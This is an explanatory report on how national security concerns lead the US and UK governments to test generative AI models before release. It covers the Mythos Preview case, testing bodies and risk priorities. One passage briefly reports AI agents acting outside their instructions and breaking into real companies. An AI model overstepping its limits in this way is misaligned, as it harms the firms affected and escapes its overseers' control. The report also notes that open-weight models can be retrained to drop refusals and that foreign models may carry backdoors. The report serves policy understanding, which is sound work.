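# How and why national security concerns drive governments to understand generative AI

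## What governments are trying to understand, and which bodies do it

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, code, images or actions in response to a prompt. Private companies build nearly all the most capable ones, chiefly in the United States and China. Governments worried about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons or the strength of their rivals therefore start with little inside knowledge of these models. They have to persuade the companies to share what they know, or test the models themselves. Since 2023 several governments have set up units to test models, and most of the public evidence about these units comes from the United States and the United Kingdom.

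### From training to release

A language model, the most common kind of generative model, is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters start at random values. Software splits a large amount of text into tokens, which are fragments of a few letters each, and at each point the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the error is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls towards 0. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

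The resulting model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on tasks with results a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to run. Around this stage they also add *safeguards* (refusal training, filters and monitoring) to stop the model from giving harmful help. Refusal training changes the model's parameters so that it declines requests such as how to make a nerve agent. Filters are separate programs that read questions or answers and block harmful ones. Like monitoring, they usually run alongside the model on the company's computers.

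That difference matters when a company releases a model. A company that offers its model through an app or a programming interface keeps the parameters on its own servers, so it can tighten a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. If it instead publishes the parameters for download, the model is called an *open-weight model*, and the company can no longer control or withdraw it. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is an example. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the company's filters, and someone with moderate skill can often train it not to refuse requests.

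A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but was no longer one by 2026.

### Why somebody has to measure

Before training a model, a developer knows how many parameters it will have, what data will go in and how much computing power the training will use. From this, the developer can forecast the model's average prediction error fairly well. But no formula can turn that average into a forecast of specific skills, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a web browser, and researchers cannot yet get a full list of such skills by examining the trained model's parameters. Developers therefore mostly have to train a model to find out what it can do.

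Useful and dangerous abilities are also hard to separate, because the skill needed to fix a software flaw can also be used to exploit it. In 2026, the US developer Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). The article also cites US media reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had obtained access and was running its own tests.

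When an outside body tests a model in this way before the developer releases it, the testing is called *pre-deployment evaluation*. The main American example is the work of a small unit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, when the unit was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that it had done more than 40 evaluations. These included evaluations of models already on the market and of some unreleased ones.

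How much an evaluator finds depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, time and computing power used to bring out the most a model can do. A model that misses a software flaw in a single reply may find it if it can run code and try a hundred times. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, because a better-equipped user might succeed where the evaluator did not. Evaluators also need to check how a model succeeded. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), gives an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An evaluator who looks only at whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

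*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with other means already available. To measure it, an evaluator might give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine and textbooks, then compare how far each gets with the same laboratory procedure. The result depends on the baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. This standard is looser because it counts facts that anyone could have looked up in a minute.

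The test that FedScoop describes shows both the need for measurement and its limits. Scale AI, a US company that builds data sets and tests for AI, developed it with the NIST unit and published it in October 2026 as DualChem. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers at doctoral level checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically right about half the time, while the best reached roughly 67%. The results on safeguards were odder, because models still answered most of the questions they flagged as potentially dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said her team could not find the expected link between a model's assessment of the risks and benefits and whether it answered. A description of the training method could not have revealed this. However, the accuracy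 figures are only indirect evidence of uplift, since they score the models' answers and don't measure what a novice could do with them in a laboratory.

### What a state may want to know

Governments want at least three kinds of knowledge about AI, though they tend to speak of "understanding" it as if it were one task. A test that suits one kind can give misleading results about another.

One thing governments want to know is whether a criminal group, a hostile intelligence service or a lone amateur could do more damage with a model than without it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the home page of the renamed testing unit, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks on which the unit's evaluations concentrate. Evaluators want to test the model with its safeguards weakened or switched off, because a determined attacker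 will look for ways around them and because a refusal is weak evidence of what the model can do. NIST says developers often supply models in this state.

A state also needs to know the faults of systems that it will use itself. It needs to test these systems with their safeguards on, as officials will use them, and the worries are different: wrong answers, data leaks, hidden instructions, and behaviour that changes after an update. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, has an agreement with the centre to support evaluation at the point of purchase for USAi, a service through which federal agencies can use AI models, according to a NIST news item. Dependence on the supplier is a less technical fault. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum,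 departments must ensure that nobody, including companies, can disable, degrade or modify without prior approval an AI system that US forces rely on. Benchmarks would not reveal this weakness, because it depends on contracts and on who holds the parameters.

Lastly, governments want to understand how far their rivals have progressed. In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made an early case for treating this as a security matter. SCSP's *Generative AI* judged that Chinese models lagged behind American ones but that China was one of very few countries able to build frontier language models. It also warned that a country that lost the lead would be exposed to rivals' technological dominance. Its comparison of the two countries is now three years old, but the US centre has since begun making such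 comparisons routinely. It evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2. Evaluators have to test every model on the same tasks under the same conditions, and repeat the tests often because the ranking changes within months.

Foreign models fall under all three headings. An American official may ask whether a Chinese model would help an attacker, whether it contains a backdoor (a hidden means of access or control) that would endanger anyone who installs it, and how it ranks against American models. The centre's duties, as listed on the NIST page, cover all three questions. A model that ranks well behind the leaders may still endanger the office that runs it.

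### The bodies

Seven organisations recur in the public record. The table gives their position in late 2026.

| Body | Country | Parent ministry | Status | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | United States | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Civilian | Makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations, assesses foreign models |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | United States | Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War | Security | Gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks; under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability |
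| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | United States | Department of Homeland Security | Civilian, with a security task | Protects federal civilian networks and coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | United States | Department of Energy | Security | Maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation; contributes nuclear expertise to model testing |
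| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Civilian, with a security task | Tests frontier models and their safeguards, and researches AI risks |
| Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | United Kingdom | None; it answers to the Foreign Secretary | Security | Gathers signals intelligence and protects government communications |
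| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | United Kingdom | Part of GCHQ | Security, with a public role | Advises government, companies and the public on cyber defence, and helps with serious incidents |

The status column is a simplification, because a civilian unit can also work with classified material. The US centre does so under agreements with developers that allow for testing in classified environments. The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on testing AI for national security risks. Specialists from elsewhere in government contribute knowledge that a standards institute lacks, both through the taskforce and sometimes by joining an evaluation directly. For example, evaluations can require judging whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and for nuclear weapons very few people outside the Energy Department and the armed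 forces can do that.

The table also doesn't show the size of these bodies. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press, although the United States has far more frontier developers. In November 2026 it had no permanent director. CISA had gone almost two years without a confirmed director when Trump named a new candidate on 9 November, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*, and House Democrats counted nearly 1,000 staff whom the administration had dismissed, sidelined or pushed out. The arrangements were also still changing. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the US centre would move to the White House.

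### Names and dates

Both specialist testing units were originally called an "AI Safety Institute" and have since been renamed. The British government renamed its unit the AI Security Institute in February 2025, placed more emphasis on crime and national security, and said explicitly that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. Its initials stayed the same, so older documents are easy to misread.

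The American unit has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first change in June 2025, promising that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The unit stayed inside NIST, and its new job was to help industry, evaluate security risks and watch foreign systems.

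The second change was mostly one of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order published on the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) page. It directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes people at every mental task. But the order keeps the existing federal definition of AI, according to a Space.com article on NASA's compliance, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so a system needs no new ability to qualify for the new term. The US centre's duties also barely changed, and the list on its page in late 2026 matches the one from June 2025 almost item for item, with "SI" in place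 of "AI".

- April 2023: the UK government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, with £100 million in initial funding.
- 1–2 November 2023: the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; in the same week Britain and the United States each announce an AI Safety Institute.
- August 2024: the US institute signs its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.
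- November 2024: the US institute sets up the TRAINS Taskforce.
- 14 February 2025: the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that the US institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security.
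- 29 September 2026: Trump orders the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".
- By 12 October 2026: CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

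## Why security agencies want to know before a model is released

People who think governments should examine a model before its release, rather than wait to test it as any customer can, give five reasons: developers hold the knowledge about their models, software flaws take time to repair, only agencies know certain things about weapons and adversaries, agencies want to use the tools themselves, and they fear that a rival will surprise them. All five arguments came up in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it declined to release to the public.

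### Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

News of Claude Mythos Preview first got out in late March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed an unpublished blog post through a misconfigured website system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a newsletter column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at the company. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code or inputs that use a flaw to break into a system.

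Anthropic said that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them. For many of the others, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash would let Anthropic prove later what it had known, but outsiders could not check those claims until it released the details.

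Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use to find and fix their own flaws first. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reports that the company had also briefed senior US officials, including some at CISA and at the US centre, then called CAISI, on the model's uses in attack and defence. Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether anyone had accepted.

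The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were fighting over the label in court. Even so, on the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. The date suggests that the Treasury had some warning, either from Anthropic or from the leak. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting.

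Accounts differ on who decided to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out". IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that a European Commission spokesman welcomed the decision as a temporary halt. In its announcement, Anthropic described holding the model back as company policy. It did not plan a general release of this model and wanted better safeguards before offering others as strong. None of the three cited a law that would have let a government stop the release.

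In London, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury opened urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre, Reuters (2026) reported on 12 April, citing the *Financial Times*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself, and ministers promptly shared its findings with business leaders. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), a letter of 15 April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote that the institute had found Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any earlier model it had assessed, and that it now estimated such abilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed, at the request of the Bank's governor, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries.

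US officials soon went from warning others to trying to get the model themselves. On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quoted an official saying that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's products. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos.

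In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Its reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

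CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed within weeks, on 5 May, and Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that Mythos had helped prompt the White House, which had until then taken a light-touch approach, to consider a formal review of new models. On the day of the order, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations, twice the number the White House had opposed admitting in April, after several weeks of work with the government and others. By August the government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to an opinion column in Semafor.

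### The company knows first

A model's abilities show only when someone runs it, and before release only the developer can do that. A government without access will learn of a dangerous ability when the company chooses to announce it, when someone leaks it, or when an attacker uses it.

In the Mythos case, Anthropic knew what the model could do and also held details of thousands of unpatched flaws. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that a private company now had exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. An intelligence service would normally guard such a collection as a state secret.

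Anthropic briefed officials without being legally required to, as far as the public record shows. But an official who has only the company's account cannot tell whether it is right. Kendall and Jarvis justified the AI Security Institute on this ground, saying it gives the government an independently verified assessment. Voluntary briefing also depends on goodwill, and a company in a worse dispute with its government, or in more of a hurry to sell, might disclose less.

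### Time to repair

A software flaw stays dangerous until the software's maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. Whoever first gets a model that can find such flaws therefore has an advantage. That advantage shrinks as competitors catch up and ends once one of them releases an equivalent open-weight model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Platformer in April that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws. By this argument, earlier notice of a model gives defenders more time to fix flaws.

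A hypothetical example illustrates how much difference a month of notice can make. Suppose one agency learns of a model's abilities 30 days before its first release and another learns of them on release day. Suppose also that an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months after release, and that the most important repairs take 135 days. Each agency starts work as soon as it knows, and a month counts as 30 days.

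| | Told 30 days before release | Told on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before first release | 30 days | None |
| Notice before the open-weight equivalent, 4-month lag | 150 days | 120 days |
| Notice before the open-weight equivalent, 7-month lag | 240 days | 210 days |
| Repairs finished, 4-month lag | 15 days early | 15 days late |
| Repairs finished, 7-month lag | 105 days early | 75 days early |

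With the short lag, the extra month decides whether the repairs are ready in time only because they take between 120 and 150 days. If they took 90 days, both agencies would finish in time. If they took 200, both would be late, and systems would stay exposed after the four-month mark for 50 days under the first agency and 80 under the second. With the long lag, the extra month would be decisive only if the repairs took between 210 and 240 days.

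The month matters more if the company opens the model to the public on release day and attackers bypass its safeguards. Defenders working with the first agency would then have had 30 days to prepare, while the others would have had none. A thief who stole the model's parameters could eliminate that lead. The benefit also depends on the agency telling the software's maintainers what it finds, since it cannot repair most of the software itself.

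With Mythos, defenders got their head start mainly because Anthropic first released the model only to chosen partners. Even an agency that heard of it on 7 April had time before the public could use it.

The argument also depends on which skill has improved. If older models could already find the same flaws, attackers could too, and the head start was smaller than it looked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a large advance in writing exploits but could not determine how much the model had improved at finding flaws. Better exploit writing mostly shortens the time between a flaw becoming known and someone exploiting it, which makes installing fixes quickly at least as important for defenders as finding flaws early.

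### What only the agencies know

A company's own staff can't judge whether some of a model's answers are dangerous, especially those about nuclear weapons, because the necessary knowledge is classified. An agency with that knowledge has to review these answers before the model is released if it wants the company to block the dangerous ones in time.

Security agencies stockpile exploits for later cyber operations, as Defense One notes. If a model finds a flaw that an agency is secretly using against a foreign network, only the agency knows the flaw is valuable for that reason. The agency also has to consider whether American systems have the same flaw. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected "a real equity conversation" over such cases, meaning a debate about whether to exploit a flaw or have it fixed. A developer that doesn't know about the exploit can't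 take part in that debate.

Classified knowledge is a good reason to let specialists judge particular answers about weapons or live operations, but a poor reason to keep all testing inside security agencies. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos on simulated company networks and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Nothing in its account of the method depends on a state secret, and ministers were citing the results eight days after the announcement.

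### Wanting the tool

Agencies that attack foreign networks and defend their own could use a model like Mythos for both. The earlier they have it, the more flaws they can exploit before others fix them. A person familiar with the thinking of several intelligence agencies told Defense One that the agencies wanted secure code and also wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities. The Semafor column argued that the real use of the 30-day submission was to give the government a head start on what was coming, for both offence and defence.

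The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the best evidence that this motive is strong, since the agency's parent department was arguing in court that the supplier was a danger. But the motive conflicts with the case for early repair, because an agency that relies on a flaw has a reason to leave it open. An agency that uses the model may also prefer that few others have it, and if computing power were short, each new customer would compete with the government for capacity. No public evidence shows that these interests were behind the White House's objection in April, but they would create a conflict of interest in any system where the agencies that judge a model's release also want to use it.

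Eagerness to adopt AI is itself a risk. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (December 2023), Janjeva, Harris and colleagues argued that security thinking focused too much on people who mean harm. They warned that officials and companies could also cause harm through "improper AI adoption", which means acquiring and using AI systems in misguided ways, perhaps for fear of missing out. Their research, for a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, drew on interviews with more than 50 experts.

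Janjeva and colleagues saw an imbalance between attackers and defenders. If a model writes faulty malware, the attacker loses little and tries again, but a similar error in a defender's work could open a serious breach. Users also tend to trust fluent answers too much. Janjeva and colleagues judged the tools of 2023 too unreliable for the highest-stakes security work, but those models are now long out of date. Their concern about careless use has held up better. In April 2026 a White House official said that any new technology for federal use would need a technical evaluation period, according to AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Two days later, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos.

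### Fear of surprise

If American developers are ahead, a new American model shows what rivals will be able to do later, and an agency that studies it now can prepare for the foreign equivalent. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that China was already exploiting American models to speed up its own work and would weaponize Mythos-level capabilities once it had them. Agencies therefore also have a reason to ask how well a developer protects its model from theft.

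Testing American models before release works only as long as those models are ahead. It would reveal nothing about a rival that had moved ahead in secret. A government needs ordinary intelligence work to learn about such a rival. Fear of a rival can also push a government to hurry its own developers, which leaves less time for testing.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey published on 2 September 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests that many security professionals feel this tension. The respondents, who ranged from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, answered 70 questions. For 61% of them, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people, was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of continued US leadership in AI. 40% put the chance of such a catastrophe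 by 2050 at 5% or more, so the 61% figure does not mean that most respondents expected one.

The announcement gives sizes for the specialist groups (42 people on cybersecurity, 42 on nuclear questions and 25 on chemical and biological weapons) but no total for the main survey, and IST does not claim that its sample was random. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. The 61% is therefore fair evidence that some experienced people share the worry, but a weak estimate of how common it is in the profession. Of the 42 cybersecurity specialists, 57% (about 24 people) expected the balance to shift towards attackers in the near term.

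### Exaggeration and company interest

Sceptics respond that talk of national security exaggerates the danger and benefits AI companies. A developer that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising it. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," one US official complained to Axios. In its announcement of Mythos, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy that would benefit a leading American developer.

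Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. According to Epoch AI, serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations did rise, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but part of the rise may be due to Anthropic's spending on a very large search just beforehand.

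The evidence for the company's claim is stronger on exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute also found a real advance, but warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

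Even an independent result can be reported in ways that give readers different ideas of the danger. The ministers' letter called the model "substantially more capable", while Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that the institute had found it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than any earlier model.

Warnings against overreaction predate Mythos. Janjeva and colleagues held that generative AI mostly enlarges existing threats such as fraud and disinformation. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, urged officials to watch for catastrophic risks without fixating on the worst cases. The best reply to the sceptics is that exaggeration is a reason to test early and independently, because a government that cannot check a company's claims must either believe or ignore them. That reply fails if the government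 lacks the people to do the checking. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology survey complained of this shortage, and one described a policy community with "no independent capacity for evaluation".

### Knowing without being able to act

Early knowledge of a model is of little use to a government that can't act on it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that the US centre had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests. British officials had a respected testing institute, but Kendall and Jarvis said the steps they asked businesses to take were the same ones recommended against traditional attacks. On 22 April, a group of financial firms and authorities convened by the Bank of England declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Three weeks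 later, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed, but the statement set no new requirements.

The warnings may still have been useful. A board that has put off replacing an old system may act when a minister tells it that the threat is growing faster than expected, even if the advice is familiar. But the clearest practical gain came from organisations that had the model and controlled the software. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws found by its partners by 2 June, though that count doesn't show how many they had repaired.

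Secrecy makes it harder to act on a finding, because a hospital or a water company can't use the extra month if it never hears of the finding. The White House did not plan to publish the framework it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic for assessing cyber risks, and critics compared this to approving medicines in secret. The Semafor columnist thought the secrecy was defensible because the government would want to keep an offensive advantage to itself.

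## Which risks security agencies put first

Evaluators who get a new model for a few weeks have time to test only a handful of its hundreds of possible harmful uses. In late 2026, cyberattacks come first on nearly every official list of priorities, followed by biological and chemical weapons. Agents that act outside their instructions joined the lists only that autumn, after some had broken into real companies. Influence operations, which the British government once expected to become as serious as hacking, have almost disappeared from the lists.

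### How a risk gets onto the list

A model may give a large uplift towards a trivial harm, or a tiny uplift towards a terrible one. The simplest way to compare such cases is to multiply:

added risk = (probability of harm with the model − probability of harm without it) × severity

The subtraction gives a low score to serious harms that AI barely changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 medium-sized firms, that criminals break into 5% of them each year, and that each break-in costs £200,000. A new model raises the share to 7%. Suppose also that the model raises the yearly chance of somebody releasing an engineered disease from 0.01% to 0.03%, and that an outbreak would cost £100 billion.

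| | Break-ins at firms | Engineered outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability without the model | 5% for each of 10,000 firms | 0.01% |
| Yearly probability with the model | 7% for each firm | 0.03% |
| Cost of one event | £200,000 | £100 billion |
| Added expected cost per year | £40 million | £20 million |

The break-ins rank first because their added expected cost is twice that of the outbreak. But the outbreak figure depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If the model raised that probability to 0.1% instead of 0.03%, the outbreak's added expected cost would be £90 million and it would rank first. A few years of insurance claims would show whether criminals were breaking into 5% of firms or 7%, but no record of past outbreaks could distinguish a probability of 0.03% from one of 0.1%.

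Somebody who knows which groups are trying to make such a weapon, and which step has stopped them, can estimate the risk better than by guessing. Intelligence services hold much of that knowledge, which is one reason agencies give extra weight to risks that only they can judge. Agencies also have to consider how much their own work would reduce each risk. Banks, insurers and the police already deal with break-ins, so a testing unit might prevent only 5% of the added cost in the example, or £2 million. A classified review of the model's answers would be worth £10 million if it led the developer to block the dangerous ones and this halved the added risk of an outbreak. In that case, the agency should start with the outbreak, even though the break-ins are the larger risk.

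The formula also treats a loss of £100 billion in one month as equal to the same sum spread over centuries. A country might not recover from the sudden loss, so officials can reasonably rank catastrophes higher than they would by using the formula alone.

The agencies' public lists contain no such sums. British analysts instead use words with fixed numerical ranges, which the UK Government published with its 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. "Remote chance" means 0–5%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. This scale works well for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but it's too coarse for catastrophes, because 0.03%, 0.1% and 4% all count as a remote chance. In the example, the added expected cost of an outbreak could be anything from nothing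 to almost £5 billion within that band.

### Four official lists

The British assessment of 2023 is the only one of the four that ranks risks. Its analysts drew on intelligence, research and expert opinion, and looked ahead to 2025. They judged digital risks such as hacking and fraud the most likely and the most damaging. They expected risks to politics and society to become as significant as the digital ones, and physical risks to rise as companies built AI into infrastructure. They listed instructions for weapons last among six types of risk, but did not say the list was in order. They did not cover military uses.

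The American lists are shorter and give no probabilities. The US centre's June 2025 mandate covered cyber, biological and chemical risks, which remain its focus. According to Investing News Network's summary, the mandate also covered foreign models, including how people adopt and use adversaries' systems. Executive Order 14409, a year later, was narrower still, because its classified threshold concerns only cyber capability.

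The newest list comes from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to examine three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those that can do good or harm), and "model control and accountability". RedState (2026), a partisan outlet, reported the request, and its account matches the wire report in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

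| List | Date | What it names | What it does not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK assessment to 2025 | 2023 | Hacking, flaws in AI systems themselves, loss of trust in information, political influence, careless use, weapon instructions | Military uses, theft of a model's parameters |
| US centre's mandate | June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical misuse, foreign models | Influence operations, nuclear weapons |
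| Threshold in Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Cyber capability | Any other ability |
| Super Intelligence Force's request to the science advisers | October 2026 | Cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, model control and accountability | Influence operations, foreign models |

A threshold needs something to measure. Evaluators can count the simulated networks a model breaks into, but they have no comparable score for a novice's progress towards a pathogen, at least not one they can collect in a few days. The narrow threshold in the June 2026 order should therefore not be read as a finding that biology had become less dangerous. Even so, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold, however worried officials at the US centre were.

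The Force's charter apparently covers more than the three areas sent to the science advisers. According to press reports gathered in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. The three areas are therefore better evidence of what the Force wanted to examine first than of its full range of concerns.

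Its chairman, Jay Clayton, who is also Director of National Intelligence, added the risk of falling behind. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase every other danger, especially from adversaries. This risk is hard to fit into the formula because the harm could be almost anything and the probability depends on what a rival would do with its lead. In practice it limits action on the other risks, since an official who accepts it will hesitate to slow an American developer to reduce a smaller one.

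### Cyberattack

Hacking has the best evidence of any risk on these lists, because victims report attacks and investigators can count them. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to 31 August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed 75% of the attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

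In the review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged it highly likely (a probability of 80–90% on the British scale) that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The centre thought it equally likely that China, Russia and other states would by then use AI routinely in their cyber operations. Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and was best placed to do so, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied such accusations.

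The severity of an attack is easier to estimate than its likelihood. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, and Constantin reports the NCSC's view that the attack was one reason the British economy grew by only 0.1% that quarter. In December 2025, an attack on Poland's energy grid could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for that attack.

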